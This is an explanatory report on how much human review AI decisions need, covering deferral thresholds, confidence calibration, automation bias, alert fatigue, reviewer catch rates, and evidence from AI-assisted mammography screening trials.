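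Each agent's threshold was chosen on half the cases and tested on the other half. An agent qualified if it and its reviewer together met a 76% reliability target with 95% statistical confidence. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Over 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more human reviews than Sonnet 5, despite being slightly more accurate on its own.

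The explanation is how well each agent's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. If you pick one right and one wrong verdict at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, where 50% would be chance. As a result, the verdicts Sonnet 5 issued without review were right about 84% of the time, against 78% for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 agents, accuracy was essentially uncorrelated with how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones. In *Introducing READY*, Xue, Chatrath and Zhu conclude that being accurate and knowing when to escalate are different skills.

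The exact percentages should be read with some caution. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and ranked its cases better, yet it needed human review for 61.9% of them, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3. The agents state their confidence in coarse steps, and Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents over a range of targets.

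The larger caveat is that no person reviewed these verdicts. The study assumes that a reviewer gets 90% of the deferred cases right, so no threshold can bring the combined system's accuracy above 90%. Even at a target of 85%, every agent needs review of more than 90% of its cases. Chatrath and colleagues also report the minimum reviewer accuracy each agent would need to qualify, which is 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4.

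### When the estimated probability is wrong

The break-even rule works only if p, the estimated chance of error, is reliable. A system is *well calibrated* if about 10% of the cases it gives a 10% chance of error are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of case. Current systems can be badly calibrated. In the READY tests, Gemini models gave 100% confidence ratings on up to 73% of cases, though none of the three got more than 72% right overall. Taking those ratings literally would mean setting p to zero and reviewing none of those cases.

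The usual remedy is to group cases by stated confidence and measure how often each group is wrong. This works well for a break-even point of 2.3%, but one of 0.11% takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.11%, a reviewer would have to check about 2,600 cases and find no errors. A threshold that fits past cases may also fail on new ones. When Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds that exactly hit their targets, only 46% met them on held-out cases. With a safety margin of five percentage points, 95% did.

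When a high-stakes action loses little from delay, a rough estimate of the chance of error will often do. In the $10,000 example, reviewing a renewal that is certainly right wastes $8, while skipping one with a 1% chance of error gives up a benefit of about $62, so the doctor should review doubtful cases. The case for doing so is much weaker when the delay loss is $100, because an unnecessary review then wastes $107. Well-calibrated estimates are most valuable when both errors and delays are expensive.

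### Rare catastrophes

Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 billion loss. With the same doctor and costs, the break-even error rate is about one in a billion. No test could show that a system is that reliable, so review is worthwhile under the formula at any measurable error rate.

That seems like the right answer, but the calculation behind it is unreliable. The probability used to get the expected loss of $10,000 is little more than a guess. The calculation also treats a tiny chance of ruin as equivalent to a certain loss of $10,000, which few organisations would accept. And a reviewer who catches 70% of errors still lets 30% of the catastrophes through.

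An organisation can add a limit on the worst outcomes to its comparison of averages. READY has an optional constraint that can cap either the probability of a specified severe event or the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. The percentage chosen is crucial. Suppose policy A loses $1,000 in 1% of cases and policy B loses $100,000 in 0.01% of them. Both lose an average of $10 per case overall and $1,000 per case in the worst 1%. The difference shows only in a narrower tail, such as the worst 0.01%. If the organisation can name the catastrophic action in advance, it is simpler to forbid it with a hard limit.

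### Errors that come together

The formula treats each case as separate, but mistakes often have a common cause. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by AI agents on tasks with many steps. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs. The sample includes only failures, so it can't show how common such errors are, but the results suggest that once an agent has gone wrong, its later steps are likely to be wrong too.

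In 56 of the runs, the fault was in a plan or a policy, which strengthens the case for checking early. Suppose a task has ten steps and a mistake in any one of them loses $500. Reviewing a single step is worth the cost if the chance of a mistake in it exceeds 2.3%. But a mistake in the plan could spoil all ten steps and lose $5,000, so reviewing the plan is worth the cost if the chance of a mistake exceeds 0.23%.

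A similar argument applies to faults that affect many cases. If a system starts misreading the doses on 200 labels, the doctor who catches the first error can save the other 199 patients from it, so L for that review is far more than one patient's loss. Lykouris and Weng's learning algorithm allows for the value of such information by sending some posts to review mainly because it has too little data on that type of post. It lets only one of these posts wait at a time so that they don't use up the reviewers' capacity.

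The reviewer and the AI can also miss the same errors, so d has to be the catch rate for the AI's own errors. Suppose a doctor catches 90% of the errors that show in the system's summary but none of its omissions, which make up 60% of all errors. Then d is only 36%, and the break-even point for the $500 error rises from 2.3% to 4.4%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI models build and test, recommends planting known faults and counting how many the reviewer catches. This gives a good estimate of d only if the planted faults resemble the real ones. The paper also recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. That should make the two judgments more independent, but it raises c because the reviewer has to work out the answer instead of checking one.

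### Harms without a price

People can often agree that a check is worthwhile even if they disagree on the dollar value of a wrongly denied benefit or a breach of privacy. If p is 1% and the other numbers stay as in the first example, review is worth its cost whenever L is above $1,140, so someone who values a harm at $5,000 and someone who values it at $5 million can both support the check.

Where a range of prices for errors doesn't settle the matter, an organisation can set a reliability target and look for the cheapest way to reach it, as READY does. Nobody has to agree on a price for errors first, but the target still implies one. If a reviewer is right 90% of the time and the least doubtful case sent to review has a 30% chance of being wrong, review lowers the chance of error by 20 percentage points. At $5 a review, the organisation pays $25 for each error it prevents at that margin,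 and by not reviewing further cases, it has declined to pay more. It's better to work out this figure and ask whether anyone would defend it.

A company that runs a renewal service pays for the doctor's time, while the patient bears the delay and most of the harm from a wrong drug. If the company counts only its own losses, it will set L too low and review too few renewals.

### Reviews that a person is owed

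If a prisoner is owed a human decision on parole, p being below p* does not justify withholding it. It is sensible to send such cases to a person whatever their expected value, and to apply the formula only to the rest.

Fairness can also limit the formula. If an AI system is less certain about one group of patients, a single deferral threshold sends more of that group to the doctor, and they wait longer. Madras and colleagues add that if the doctor is biased against the group, deferring more of its cases also makes the decisions less fair. They therefore train the system with a penalty for differences in error rates between groups, so that it defers less where the human decision-maker is more biased than the system. Their experiments used partly simulated decision-makers because data on real decisions were hard to obtain. Deferring less doesn't help a person who is owed a human decision,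 so in that case the remedy has to be a better reviewer.

Human reviews take up reviewers' time even when people have a right to them, so an organisation that grants such a right needs to hire enough reviewers, or other cases will be delayed.

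## How many errors do human reviewers catch under load?

A doctor's review costs the same however many errors it catches, so for the $500 renewal error, a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 20% raised the break-even point from 2.3% to about 7.8%. If 5% of renewals are wrong, a clinic whose doctor catches 70% of the errors spends about $171 on pay and delay for each one caught. At a 20% catch rate it spends $600, more than the $500 the error would have cost.

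Some experiments have found catch rates that low. But the rate varies with the task, the tool and how long the reviewer has been working, so these experiments don't provide a single number for the formula.

### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias works partly through anchoring. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before they form their own. The reviewer then looks for a reason to reject the answer instead of working the case out, and accepts it if nothing looks wrong. Accepting also takes less work and is usually right. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more as an answer gets harder to check independently, which would make the bias worst in the cases that most need a reviewer.

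The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were staged and no patient was at risk, so these aren't rates for a working clinic. But the readers still followed the suggestions, even though a 30% error rate ought to have made them suspicious.

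That comparison is between wrong and correct suggestions, so it can't show how the radiologists would have done without any. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) provides this baseline. On cases that the AI got wrong, clinicians were right 63% of the time on their own and 53% of the time when they saw the AI's answer. Their false positive rate rose from 28% to 44%. Most of the errors in this test came from the difficulty of the cases rather than the AI's advice.

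Tests with language models have had similar results. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects, which are compatible because a tool can raise average accuracy while its users miss most of its mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the most encouraging result of this kind. In a randomised crossover trial, pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's answer in only 32 readings, or 0.6%, and improved more often than that. But that 0.6% is a share of all readings, including those where the AI was right, so the result shows that the tool helped on balance, not what share of its errors the pathologists caught. Reviewers can also overrule an AI that is right, as radiologists sometimes do in cancer screening.

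### Confident about faulty code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people oversee a coding agent. Each participant had the agent write six short Python functions. Two were correct, two had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and two had a defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, test it and question the agent.

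Reviewers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were barely more confident when they had found the defect, so their ratings would not have identified the reviews that missed defects.

Most participants who missed a defect had tried to check the agent's work. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges but ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor asking the agent to check its own work exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the total should then have been zero. Across the 43 misses, participants relied on the automatic checks alone in six and ran only generic checks in 23. In five they tested for the wrong problem, in another five they produced evidence of the defect without recognising it, and in four they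 recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on the repair, but the difference still suggests that catching more defects requires longer reviews. A manager who sets a target of six minutes per review may unknowingly lower the catch rate.

The 39% is an average across defects whose individual fix rates ranged from 8% to 75%. Some participants said the tasks felt unimportant. Participants also worked on one task at a time with nobody waiting, so a reviewer with a full queue might well do worse.

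### Warnings that people stop reading

Alert fatigue starts with false alarms. Doctors suffer no harm from dismissing needless warnings, and after enough repetitions it becomes a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians then overlook true alerts as well. AI agents that keep asking for permission can create the same habit, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi call approval fatigue.

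Hospital prescribing software provides the most evidence. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. It also cites a finding that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when a patient's visit produced more of them. At one large medical centre, the software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them, all but about four, clinically insignificant.

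But doctors who override an alert may still act on the problem it flagged, so an override rate is not a miss rate. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, but in 283 of those cases they said they would measure the blood pressure again, and in another 179 they said they would discuss it with the patient. Those are sensible responses if the doctors followed through.

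*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about painkillers that some patients break down slowly for genetic reasons. Doctors overrode 37% of these warnings, well below the median for interaction alerts. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a drug before and about 4% otherwise. They may have reasoned that the patient had already tolerated the drug, rather than dismissing the alert by reflex. To calculate a catch rate, a hospital has to know which overridden alerts were right. The same is true of the warnings that a Citigroup trader overrode, which the section on trading describes.

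### Rare errors, long shifts and lost practice

If one renewal in a thousand is dangerous and a doctor reads 20 an hour, the doctor sees a dangerous one about every 50 hours. The rest of the time, careful and careless reading have the same result. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed AI users before their experiment, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

The experiment hints at how quickly this happens. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. It would be alarming if it held up, because in a good system nearly every error comes after a long run of correct answers.

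Attention also declines with time on the task, even if the mix of cases stays the same, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings.

Reviewers' skills decline more slowly. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the practice an operator needs to step in when it fails. A doctor who only approves renewals has fewer chances to work out a dose, and a trainee may never learn how. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AI-written consultation notes. Clinicians do some of their diagnostic thinking while they write, so a tool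 that writes the note may take away some of that thinking.

Using AI could plausibly erode reviewers' skill, but there is little evidence on this from AI oversight. In the coding experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, so reviewers who lost skill would probably fix fewer. But people with more experience of AI agents did no better or worse than the others. If use quickly weakened people's ability to oversee, the heavy users should have done worse, although a sample of 36 could easily miss a moderate effect. A better test would follow the same reviewers for years.

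### What AI does to clinicians' workload

If AI made clinicians' work easier, they might have more attention left for checking its output. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of 2,885 health professionals in seven countries. All the studies used validated questionnaires, such as NASA's Task Load Index, which asks people to rate how demanding, hurried and effortful a task was.

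The results varied by type of tool, with the clearest gains from ambient documentation software, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Clinicians who used it felt less hurried, by about 1.5 standard deviations, and reported less effort, by about 1.3. These are very large effects, but each estimate comes from two studies, and the 95% confidence interval for feeling hurried runs from 0.1 to 2.8. Mental demand fell by a similar amount, but the drop was not statistically significant. Time spent on documentation did not fall significantly either.

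The odds of burnout roughly halved across three studies, but Gong and colleagues estimate that in a new setting the odds could fall by as much as 94% or rise nearly fourfold. They rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate for lower workload and low for less burnout. The users were volunteers who adopted the tools early, and follow-up rarely lasted more than three months.

Results were mixed for AI that reads medical images or gives alerts and recommendations, and some studies found a higher workload. An evaluation of software that marks suspicious areas on prostate scans found that diagnosis improved but radiologists' workload did not fall. Users of a system that predicts sepsis in children reported more work and alert fatigue. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

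None of the 21 studies used a validated instrument to measure automation bias or the burden of verification. Doctors reported less hurry and less effort with ambient documentation, but they would also report this if they had stopped reading the drafts carefully.

### When more review means less safety

Sending more cases to human reviewers, the standard advice for a risky system, can let more errors through if the reviewers tire. Each extra case then lowers the catch rate on later ones. Suppose a doctor reviews the 50 most doubtful renewals of the day, five of which are wrong, and catches 70% of the errors, or 3.5 on average. The next 50 renewals contain one more error. If reviewing those as well cuts the doctor's overall catch rate to 50%, the doctor catches three of the six errors. The clinic has doubled its spending on review, and an average of three errors get through instead of 2.5.

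Zhang and colleagues built a deferral system, FALCON, that counts how many cases the person has handled in the session. It learns by trial and error which cases to pass to the person as the count rises, while keeping the person's share of the work within a set range. Each simulated reviewer improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve.

In the harshest test, the reviewer's accuracy at classifying images fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases, while the AI's stayed at about 65%. Once the reviewer's accuracy drops below 65%, handing them a typical image makes a wrong answer more likely. Averaged over every division of work between the AI and the reviewer, FALCON was right about 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the best older method. With reviewers who hardly tired, the gap was less than one percentage point.

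All of these reviewers were simulated. They made errors at random however difficult the image was, every case tired them equally, and they never recovered during a session. Zhang and colleagues ran one further test using the decline from 78% to 66% that the mammogram study found in real radiologists. FALCON again did best, though a program still made the decisions.

The measured decline is also much smaller than the steepest simulated one. If a doctor's catch rate fell from 78% to 66%, the break-even point for the $500 error would rise only from about 2.0% to 2.4%. It is therefore reasonable, late in a shift, to raise the deferral threshold somewhat or hand over to a fresh reviewer, but nobody has shown that ordinary tiredness alone makes extra review harmful. Alert fatigue is more likely to do so, since it can affect even a rested reviewer.

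### What better-designed review can do, and what it costs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that extended use of AI wears down the attention and judgment needed to check it. They want developers to add deliberate friction at important moments, and employers to rotate reviewers and keep their skills in practice. Preston and colleagues add that training and accountability don't look like viable cures for automation bias. More optimistic designers disagree with these researchers about how much redesigning the task can help.

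Sending fewer requests is the only remedy that clearly saves reviewers' time. After the medical centre with 48 alerts per admission withdrew its system and chose more selective criteria, alerts fell by 75% and clinicians accepted the new system more readily. If dismissing an alert takes ten seconds, that saves about six minutes per admission. Some alerts can be removed without reducing safety. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one such alert, a warning about unverified home medicines that appears whenever a doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished checking it. Once the faulty alerts are gone, further cuts mean accepting some unchecked errors.

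Showing evidence with the request can also save time, but its effect on accuracy varies. In the chart-review test described earlier, reviewers were faster and more accurate when they had links to the source passages. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display for an agent that operates a web browser, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In these studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

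This is probably because a link to a passage lets the reviewer check a fact, whereas an account of the agent's steps mostly shows that it approached the task sensibly. Explanations of an AI's reasoning have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

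A system could also tell reviewers how far to trust each answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, describe a randomised trial of automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT-4o. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, is a trial of a remedy in which physicians see the model's general accuracy and a colour that signals its confidence in each case. Reading the colour would add only a second or two to each review. But a model's confidence can be a poor guide to its errors, as the READY tests showed, and a green signal on a wrong answer could make reviewers more likely to miss the error.

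Seeding the queue with known errors to measure the catch rate may also raise that rate, because it gives reviewers something to find. The nearest evidence comes from the coding experiment, where participants saw after three tasks which of their solutions had failed. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They chose better extra checks and recognised more of what they found, but didn't run extra checks more often. Practice may explain part of the gain. One participant said the failure made him suspect a trap, and such suspicion might fade over months of real work.

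Seeded test cases delay answers more when reviewers are busier. For a reviewer who can complete 20 cases an hour and receives 10, adding one test case for every 20 real ones raises the average time to an answer from 6 minutes to 6.3. If the same reviewer receives 19 real cases an hour, it raises the average from one hour to 20 hours. A team that busy should replace some low-value reviews with test cases. Getting a useful estimate also takes time, since 20 seeded errors measure a catch rate of 70% only to within about 20 percentage points.

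Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer directly counters anchoring, but it is the most expensive remedy. If working out a case takes six minutes and checking an answer takes three, a reviewer can complete 10 cases an hour instead of 20. Suppose this doubles the cost of staff time in the $500 example from $5 to $10. If the catch rate rises from 20% to 70%, the break-even point still falls from 7.8% to 3.7%. The slower review is more cost-effective only if it raises the catch rate above about 33%.

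Some evidence suggests that doctors can still benefit from an AI's help when they give their own opinion first. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. However, that result concerns diagnostic performance in general, not how well doctors catch the AI's mistakes.

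A less time-consuming compromise is selective prediction, in which the AI withholds its answer when its confidence is low and the clinician spends extra time only on those cases. In the 2025 experiment described above, it raised clinicians' accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong from 53% to 62%, almost the level of clinicians working alone. But it also "Increases False Negatives", according to the paper's full title, so it may be a poor choice where a missed disease is the main danger.

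Nearly all of these remedies assume that reviewers have time to use them. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI note-taking in healthcare. The guidance written specifically for these tools treats the clinician's verification as the central safeguard, but the documents don't define what support clinicians need during a consultation to detect invented or missing information. Atiku recommends protected time for review. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and needs three minutes to check each note would need an hour a day that the clinic couldn't use for appointments.

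## How far can human reading be reduced in cancer screening?

Radiologists who read mammograms are short of time too. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30% and cites a forecast of 40% by 2028. Researchers have therefore tested having fewer people read low-risk mammograms. Screening programmes follow women for years, so they can also count cancers found later.

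The UK invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. Most European programmes use *double reading*, in which two trained readers examine each set of images. If they disagree, the case goes to *arbitration*, where a third reader or a panel decides. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers found suspicious. *Recall* means inviting the woman back for more tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. At the two London centres that Warren and colleagues studied, fewer than one in five women recalled after double reading had cancer.

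An *interval cancer* is one that screening didn't find and that is diagnosed before the next screen. Some grow quickly or were invisible at the time of screening, so a few would occur even with perfect reading. But if a programme cuts human reading and starts missing more cancers, the number of interval cancers should rise.

### One reader instead of two

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each exam from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read exams scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

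If 90% of exams get one read and 10% get two, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 reads per exam, 45% fewer than if every exam got two. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial's actual reduction was 44%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial's margin allowed for up to 20% more interval cancers, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just inside it, so the result is *non-inferior*. It doesn't prove a reduction, because it is compatible with anything from about 62 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women to about 32 more.

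Screening with AI also found a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, a statistically significant difference. The share of healthy women correctly left alone was 98.5% in both groups. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while interval cancers numbered about 82 and 93. So radiologists with AI found nearly 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screens. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have shown up at the next screen, in which case those women gained an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm, and detecting such cancers is known as *overdiagnosis*. Counting interval cancers can't show how many of the extra cancers were found early and how many were overdiagnosed.

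MASAI shows that if a screening programme adds the kind of AI used in the trial, it can remove most second reads without a large rise in interval cancers. The trial compared one reader who had AI marks on the images with two readers who had none, so it doesn't show that a second reader adds nothing. As long as somebody reads every exam, the number of initial reads can't fall by more than half.

### No reader for low-risk exams

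To save more than that, a programme has to leave some exams unread. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* (2019) measured the trade-off on 2,652 exams from earlier studies, again with AI scores from 1 to 10. If nobody read the exams scoring 5 or below, workload would fall by 47%, but 7% of the exams with cancer would go unread. With a cut-off of 2, the figures would be 17% and 1%.

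In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) report on AITIC, a trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain. Under the trial's AI strategy, software classed low-scoring exams as normal without a human reading them. The original plan was for people to read only exams scoring above 7, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*.

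AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI strategy reduced workload by 63.6% compared with double reading. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%. AuntMinnie describes the strategy as non-inferior, but another published summary reports the opposite, so it is safer to judge the strategy by these rates. Elías-Cabot found that the increases came from ordinary digital mammograms, where detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points. Both stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast.

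AITIC had a paired design. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI, explains that every exam went through both strategies, so two radiologists also read each exam that the AI would have dismissed. If they saw a cancer that the software had scored as low risk, they could still recall the woman. The study therefore doesn't establish that nearly two-thirds of mammograms can safely go without a human reader.

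The design is good for comparing the strategies, since both were applied to the same women, and it protected the participants. But it can't show what happens to women without that safeguard. Detection rates also leave out cancers that both strategies missed. Nobody has tested how a screening service would notice its AI becoming less accurate if people no longer read the exams it dismissed.

### What the last human reads catch

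The German PRAIM study gives some idea of how many cancers a programme would miss if radiologists stopped reading the exams that AI tags as normal. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. The software tagged more than half of the exams as normal, but radiologists still read them. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged exams for which at least one radiologist used the AI viewer.

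Radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on each read of a tagged exam. With two reads per exam, the tagged exams took about 3,400 hours in total, or about 170 hours of reading and 95 recalls for each cancer found. In the exams without the tag, each cancer found took roughly 2.4 hours of reading and six recalls. At the $90 an hour used in earlier examples, reading the tagged exams cost about $15,000 per cancer before any follow-up tests. An early diagnosis may well be worth that, but a programme with too few radiologists might have a better use for their time.

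The count of 20 may also be too low. In the comparison group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers in 107,164 exams that the software classified as normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The difference could be due to chance, because the numbers are small, or to selection, because the radiologists chose which exams to read with AI. Automation bias could also explain it, since radiologists may look more quickly at an exam visibly tagged "normal". Eisemann and colleagues suggest that this bias may be useful, because the tag may discourage false recalls.

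If nobody read the tagged exams, auditing a random tenth of them would find about two cancers, far too few to tell whether the AI was getting worse. The programme would have to wait for interval cancers to appear instead, and by then it might have been sending out wrong all-clears for two or three years.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged exams, the number of reads would have fallen by 56.7% and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group. Most of that advantage presumably came from the software's other feature, a "safety net" that displays a warning when a radiologist judges a highly suspicious exam to be normal. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the rest, and it will take follow-up to determine how often they were right.

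PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI, because some radiologists read the easy exams with AI and then switched to their usual software for the others. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, and the result held up in several checks. Still, Ciurescu and colleagues point out that the larger and more precise gains come from non-randomised studies, as one would expect if selection were inflating them. Their review covers work published up to 2025, before AITIC and MASAI's interval-cancer results. They conclude that the evidence supports AI as a second reader or a triage tool, but not as a replacement for the radiologist.

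### When AI and the reader disagree

In the UK, two studies by the NHS and Google kept one human reader for every exam and used AI as the second. This halves the initial human reading but creates more disagreements for people to settle.

Warren and colleagues used past exams from 50,000 women at two London centres to measure how replacing the second reader with AI affects arbitration. They paired the original first reader's decision with either the original second reader's or the AI's. Then 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. With AI, the number of arbitrations rose by 53%. It more than doubled at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and rose by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every suggested recall.

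After arbitration, the AI arrangement was non-inferior to two human readers, but arbitration had removed most of the AI's advantage. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 32.4% of the women who later had an interval cancer, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8.8% and 5.9%. Overall, the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 exams where it had correctly suggested a recall.

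But the same arbitrators correctly overruled the AI 2,307 times when it had flagged a healthy woman, avoiding about 25 unnecessary recalls for every correct one lost. Arbitration was therefore worthwhile unless a missed chance to diagnose a cancer early does more harm than 25 unnecessary recalls, which is possible.

Recalling all 93 women might also not have found every cancer. Researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which this AI doesn't analyse. The arbitrators may have seen no change since the last one and decided that the marked area was harmless. Comparing with earlier images is one thing human readers add, but in these cases it probably misled them. A tool that analysed earlier images and gave a confidence level for each mark might persuade arbitrators more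 often when it was right.

Arbitration also uses up some of the time saved. Warren and colleagues count each arbitration as five ordinary reads and report a 40% cut in reading time, but their published totals give about 34% when counted that way. This is close to the 32% that Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) calculated from 115,973 past exams in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Arbitration rose by four exams per 100 in Warren's study. Replacing the second reader with AI saves one read per exam, so a rise of 20 per 100 would cancel the saving.

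It could easily rise more if the AI's threshold is wrong. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI in the background at 12 London sites, with a threshold based on exams from 2016. In the first two weeks, it flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Newer X-ray machines probably contributed to the AI's high initial rates, which fell to 6.7% and 10% after the researchers adjusted the threshold. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) also treats calibration as critical. A service therefore needs staff to monitor these rates, and should count their work in the cost of the AI.

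*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in the Scottish region of Grampian that used AI as an extra check. Every woman's exam first had routine double reading. If the readers decided against recall but the AI disagreed, senior readers looked again. They reviewed 1,345 exams, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. Most of these reviews took less than 30 seconds.

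That part was live, but the reported workload saving of up to 31% was simulated by assuming that AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that no recall was needed. The saving falls to 19% if three people, rather than one, review each exam that only the AI flags. The 31% figure also covers only exams that the AI could read. About 10% of exams were outside its intended use, and the saving would be 28% if those still got two readers. A software fault also kept images from 4,992 women from reaching the AI. Double reading is the obvious safe fallback in both situations, but only if the service still has enough readers.

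### Do women get their results sooner?

At the London sites, the AI finished reading a median of 17.7 minutes after the scan, while the first human reader finished after 2.08 days. A read takes about a minute, so nearly all of those two days was waiting time.

The AI's readings had no effect on care, so no woman got her result sooner. Even in live use, if AI replaced only the second reader, no result would be ready until the first reader had finished. AI could therefore shorten this step by at most the difference between 18 minutes and two days, and a programme could save that much time only on exams that no person reads.

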